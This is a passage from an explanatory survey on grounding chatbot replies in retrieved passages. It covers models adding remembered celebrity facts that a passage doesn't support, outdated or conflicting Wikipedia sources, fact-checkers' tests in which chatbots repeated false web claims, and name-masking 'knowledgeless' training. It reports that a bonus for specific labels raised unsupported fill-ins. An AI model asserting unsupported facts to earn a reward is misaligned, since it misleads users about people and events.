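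Wang and Song's experiment shows where some of the extra material comes from. In another version of their texts, they left out everything the models had to label. One text stated only that "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". The correct label for occupation was "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna chose entertainment, on the grounds that Sheryl Crow is an entertainer.

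Compared with invented names, celebrity names made GPT-5.6 Luna fill in the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often, the age 14.9 points and the country 6.8 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did this for any of the three, so the fault isn't an inevitable result of having a memory. (All three models often guessed gender from first names, even invented ones, which Wang and Song treated separately.)

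Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna filled in for celebrity names, 354 were true of the celebrity. The passages didn't support these labels, but they would have passed a check against an encyclopedia. Adding one would be harmless or even welcome in a chat about the celebrity, but if the passage were about a neighbour with the same name, the model would be attributing a fact about the celebrity to the neighbour.

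The model filled gaps most often for people who had received steady attention on Wikipedia over the previous year. For occupations, the rate was 30.7 points for these people and 7.3 points for those who had attracted attention in a single month. Total page views made no clear difference. People with steady attention have probably appeared in far more training text than people briefly in the news, so the result is consistent with the model filling gaps more readily when its memories are stronger.

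Models often connected a slightly altered name with the celebrity it resembled, but they filled in the celebrity's details much less often. When Wang and Song showed models only a celebrity's name with one letter changed, Claude connected it with the celebrity in 66% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 79% and Gemini in 95%. These rates may be high partly because the form the models filled in had a space for noting such resemblances, and because a near-identical name is often a typing error. When the altered name appeared in a text with no other information, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's details only about 1% of the time. Names that shared only a first name or surname with the celebrity had no effect.

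The researchers then added single sentences to the instructions and measured how often GPT-5.6 Luna filled in a remembered occupation:

| Added sentence | Remembered occupations, in points above invented names |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0 |
| Work as fast as you can | 20.0 |
| Annotators with low accuracy lose their place in the project | 25.7 |
| Every specific label earns a bonus | 29.3 |
| The person may only share a name with someone famous | 0.0 |

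The bonus creates the same incentive as benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". The threat is more surprising because it is a demand for accuracy. But accuracy could reasonably mean being right about the world, and the model's memory was nearly always correct by that standard.

The reminder about shared names removed the problem but made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious. When the text did indicate the person's gender, the model's accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. Replacing the name with a neutral marker also removed the problem, and raised that accuracy to 100%. A dialogue system could hide names this way only after the retriever had used them to find a passage, and would have to restore them in the reply.

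Memory can also influence a model's judgement without adding any false statement. Wang and Song had the models rate job applicants for leadership, using notes that mentioned only hobbies. Gemini never filled in a remembered fact, but on a ten-point scale it rated applicants with a celebrity's name 0.28 points higher than applicants with ordinary names, who averaged 1.08.

Dialogue models of the BART generation also learned to go beyond the passage because many of the human wizards' replies they were trained on did so. To remove this cause, Dziri and colleagues, who had measured how common these unsupported replies were, had annotators rewrite them for a dataset called FaithDial (2022). Each rewritten reply in the *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations kept to the Wikipedia sentence it was based on. Models trained on the rewritten conversations produced fewer unsupported statements. The rewriting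 also removed opinions and personal stories, such as the one about the grandfather who heard Elvis in Memphis. That suits a program, which has no personal experiences to recount, but it makes the conversations less like human ones.

### When the source is out of date

A reply that follows its passage exactly can still be wrong if the passage is wrong or out of date. FiD-RAG called Thierry Henry the current manager of Monaco because its copy of Wikipedia described him that way, but he held that job only from October 2018 to January 2019.

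Shuster and colleagues also generated a reply with RAG-Token at the same point in the conversation. RAG-Token used the same copy of Wikipedia but called Henry a French football coach and former player, which was still true two years later. A generator can't easily pick out facts that will stay true, because a 100-word passage seldom states when it was last correct. Adding the date of the copy to the input would at least allow a reply such as "he was managing Monaco in late 2018".

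Wikipedia is incomplete as well as sometimes out of date. It has no article on most people, businesses and local events, so WikiChat couldn't answer some of its users directly. It also contradicts itself. In 2025, Semnani and colleagues, who also built WikiChat, used language models to search for contradictions and estimated that a few percent of the facts in English Wikipedia conflict with another fact in it. A system that retrieves only one of two conflicting passages gets no sign of the conflict.

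A larger collection fills gaps but, as the comparison of DPR with BART's encoder showed, makes the right passage harder to find. In the same tests by Shuster and colleagues, shrinking the collection helped RAG-Token with DPR more on unseen topics than on seen ones:

| Collection | Knowledge F1, seen topics | Knowledge F1, unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| All of Wikipedia | 26.0 | 22.7 |
| First two paragraphs of every article | 27.9 | 23.7 |
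| First two paragraphs of about 3,000 articles on the dataset's topics | 28.3 | 26.3 |

On seen topics, most of the improvement from 26.0 to 28.3 came from keeping only the first two paragraphs of each article. On unseen topics, choosing the right articles mattered more. Both choices used knowledge that a real system wouldn't have. The human wizards had mostly seen opening paragraphs, and the researchers knew in advance which topics would come up. The result is therefore better evidence for a specialised assistant, such as one for a museum or a product, than for one that takes questions about anything.

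### What the open web adds

Live web search solves the problem of outdated passages in principle, but chatbots that use it still depend on Wikipedia. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports on six commercial chatbots that answered questions about news from six BBC regional services, only one of which publishes in English. English Wikipedia was the source they cited most overall, and nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English. A chatbot asked in another language about a local event may therefore rely on a distant source with different figures.

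The web also contains false pages, some made to mislead. In August 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published the results of a test it had begun in February. Shortly before publishing an article about a false claim, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. In five months, they recorded 39 major errors.

Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos, such as a fake image of an aeroplane window that three of the models called real. In one written example, a bad source led to a bad answer. A Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

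Full Fact asked the models again after publishing its articles, which was in effect a small experiment on adding a good source. Several models corrected their answers, often citing the new article, but others repeated the error even though a correction was online. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

We can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors, because Full Fact doesn't report how many answers it collected, and it chose claims that were already misleading people. OpenAI criticized the test for using a developer channel instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them.

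Chatbots did better on everyday questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims around the more sensitive subjects. The most common weaknesses, which resembled the Thierry Henry reply, were presenting outdated information as current and giving a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

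Tests with deliberate propaganda have given mixed results. The Decoder reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, rejected every false claim in August 2024. A year later it repeated 47% of them, while ChatGPT repeated 40% and Claude 10%. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia, such as the claim that Ukraine had damaged a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The two tests used different questions, so comparing them doesn't measure progress, but the difference does suggest that susceptibility to planted stories can change.

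Choosing the sources seems to help more than searching harder. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes models rating the truth of claims. From memory, they scored between 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives every verdict equal weight. Reasoning added only 0.06, and built-in web search also fell short. A curated collection of evidence raised the score from 0.27 to 0.90. The increase is so large that the evidence probably came close to stating the verdict, leaving the models little to work out. Such a collection can cover a claim only after somebody has checked it, which hasn't happened yet in the first hours after a story breaks.

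### Training models not to recall facts

Most remedies for unwanted recall leave the facts in the weights and try to stop the model from using them. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to keep the facts out of the weights. They used a program to replace each name in the training text with a placeholder made of its type and a number, such as PERSON184. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, but the numbering restarts in the next one. A model trained on this text can learn how biographies work and what singers do, but it can't learn what any particular singer did, because the singer has no consistent name across documents.

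The same masking happens when someone uses the model:

answer = restore(model(mask(question), mask(passage)))

Suppose the passage contains the sentence "Elvis Presley released 'Heartbreak Hotel' in 1956." The model would receive something like "PERSON1 released WORK2 in 1956", with a question about PERSON1's songs. It would answer WORK2, and the program would replace the placeholder with the title. "Love Me Do" would be very unlikely to appear in the reply, because no placeholder in the input stands for it.

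The researchers trained models with 135 million to 3 billion weights in pairs, one on the original text and one on the masked text, then fine-tuned both on each test. The table shows the results for a pair with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 10 billion tokens. LAMA is a set of short factual statements with a missing word, and FEVER is a test of whether evidence supports a claim. In the last three rows, BM25 supplied passages from Wikipedia.

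| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no passage | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| LAMA, with a passage | 36.6 | 42.4 |
| Google questions, retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Trivia questions, retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER, retrieved passages | 79.6 | 84.2 |

Masking almost eliminated recall and improved the use of passages. Cohen and colleagues describe the relative gain with retrieval as 20–25%. That fits the results on the two sets of questions, 26% and 20%, but the gain on FEVER was only 6%.

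The score rose most when the search missed the right passage, from 54.3 to 62.7, compared with a rise from 86.1 to 89.4 when the search found it. The knowledgeless model also abstained more, on 19% of the Google questions compared with 11%. When the models could decide whether to search, the knowledgeless model searched for 56% of those questions instead of 41%, as might be expected of a model that can recall fewer answers. Its unsupported answers fell from 21.5% to 13.2%.

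These results seem to contradict those of Tighidet and colleagues, whose models read worse when the names were unfamiliar. But those models had learned to read with real names and were given invented ones only in the test. Cohen and colleagues' models had worked with placeholders throughout, and may therefore have learned to read without relying on familiar names.

It is uncertain whether the gains would hold in a model large enough to be useful. The largest training set had 20 billion tokens, while Qwen3's developers report using 36 trillion. The ordinary models in the comparison made poor use of passages, answering only 36.6% of the LAMA questions correctly even with one, so there was much room to improve. Nobody has tested the method in open-ended conversation. The masking program misses 10–13% of names and treats "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" as two different people. Such splits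 would be common in a chat, where someone may write "Elvis" in one message and "Elvis Presley" in the next.

The clearest drawback of a knowledgeless model is that it couldn't answer factual questions without a search. The strongest current models have encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, and a knowledgeless model would give these up, including the ones that ordinary models recall easily. It would need a passage for every factual remark in a chat, and finding each passage would add delay and cost.

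A model without memory also has nothing to check a passage against. If a fake page describes the King's quarrels with the mayor of London, an ordinary model may detect that the page doesn't fit its training data. A knowledgeless model would receive only a claim that PERSON1 had criticised PERSON2, so it couldn't tell that the page was fake.
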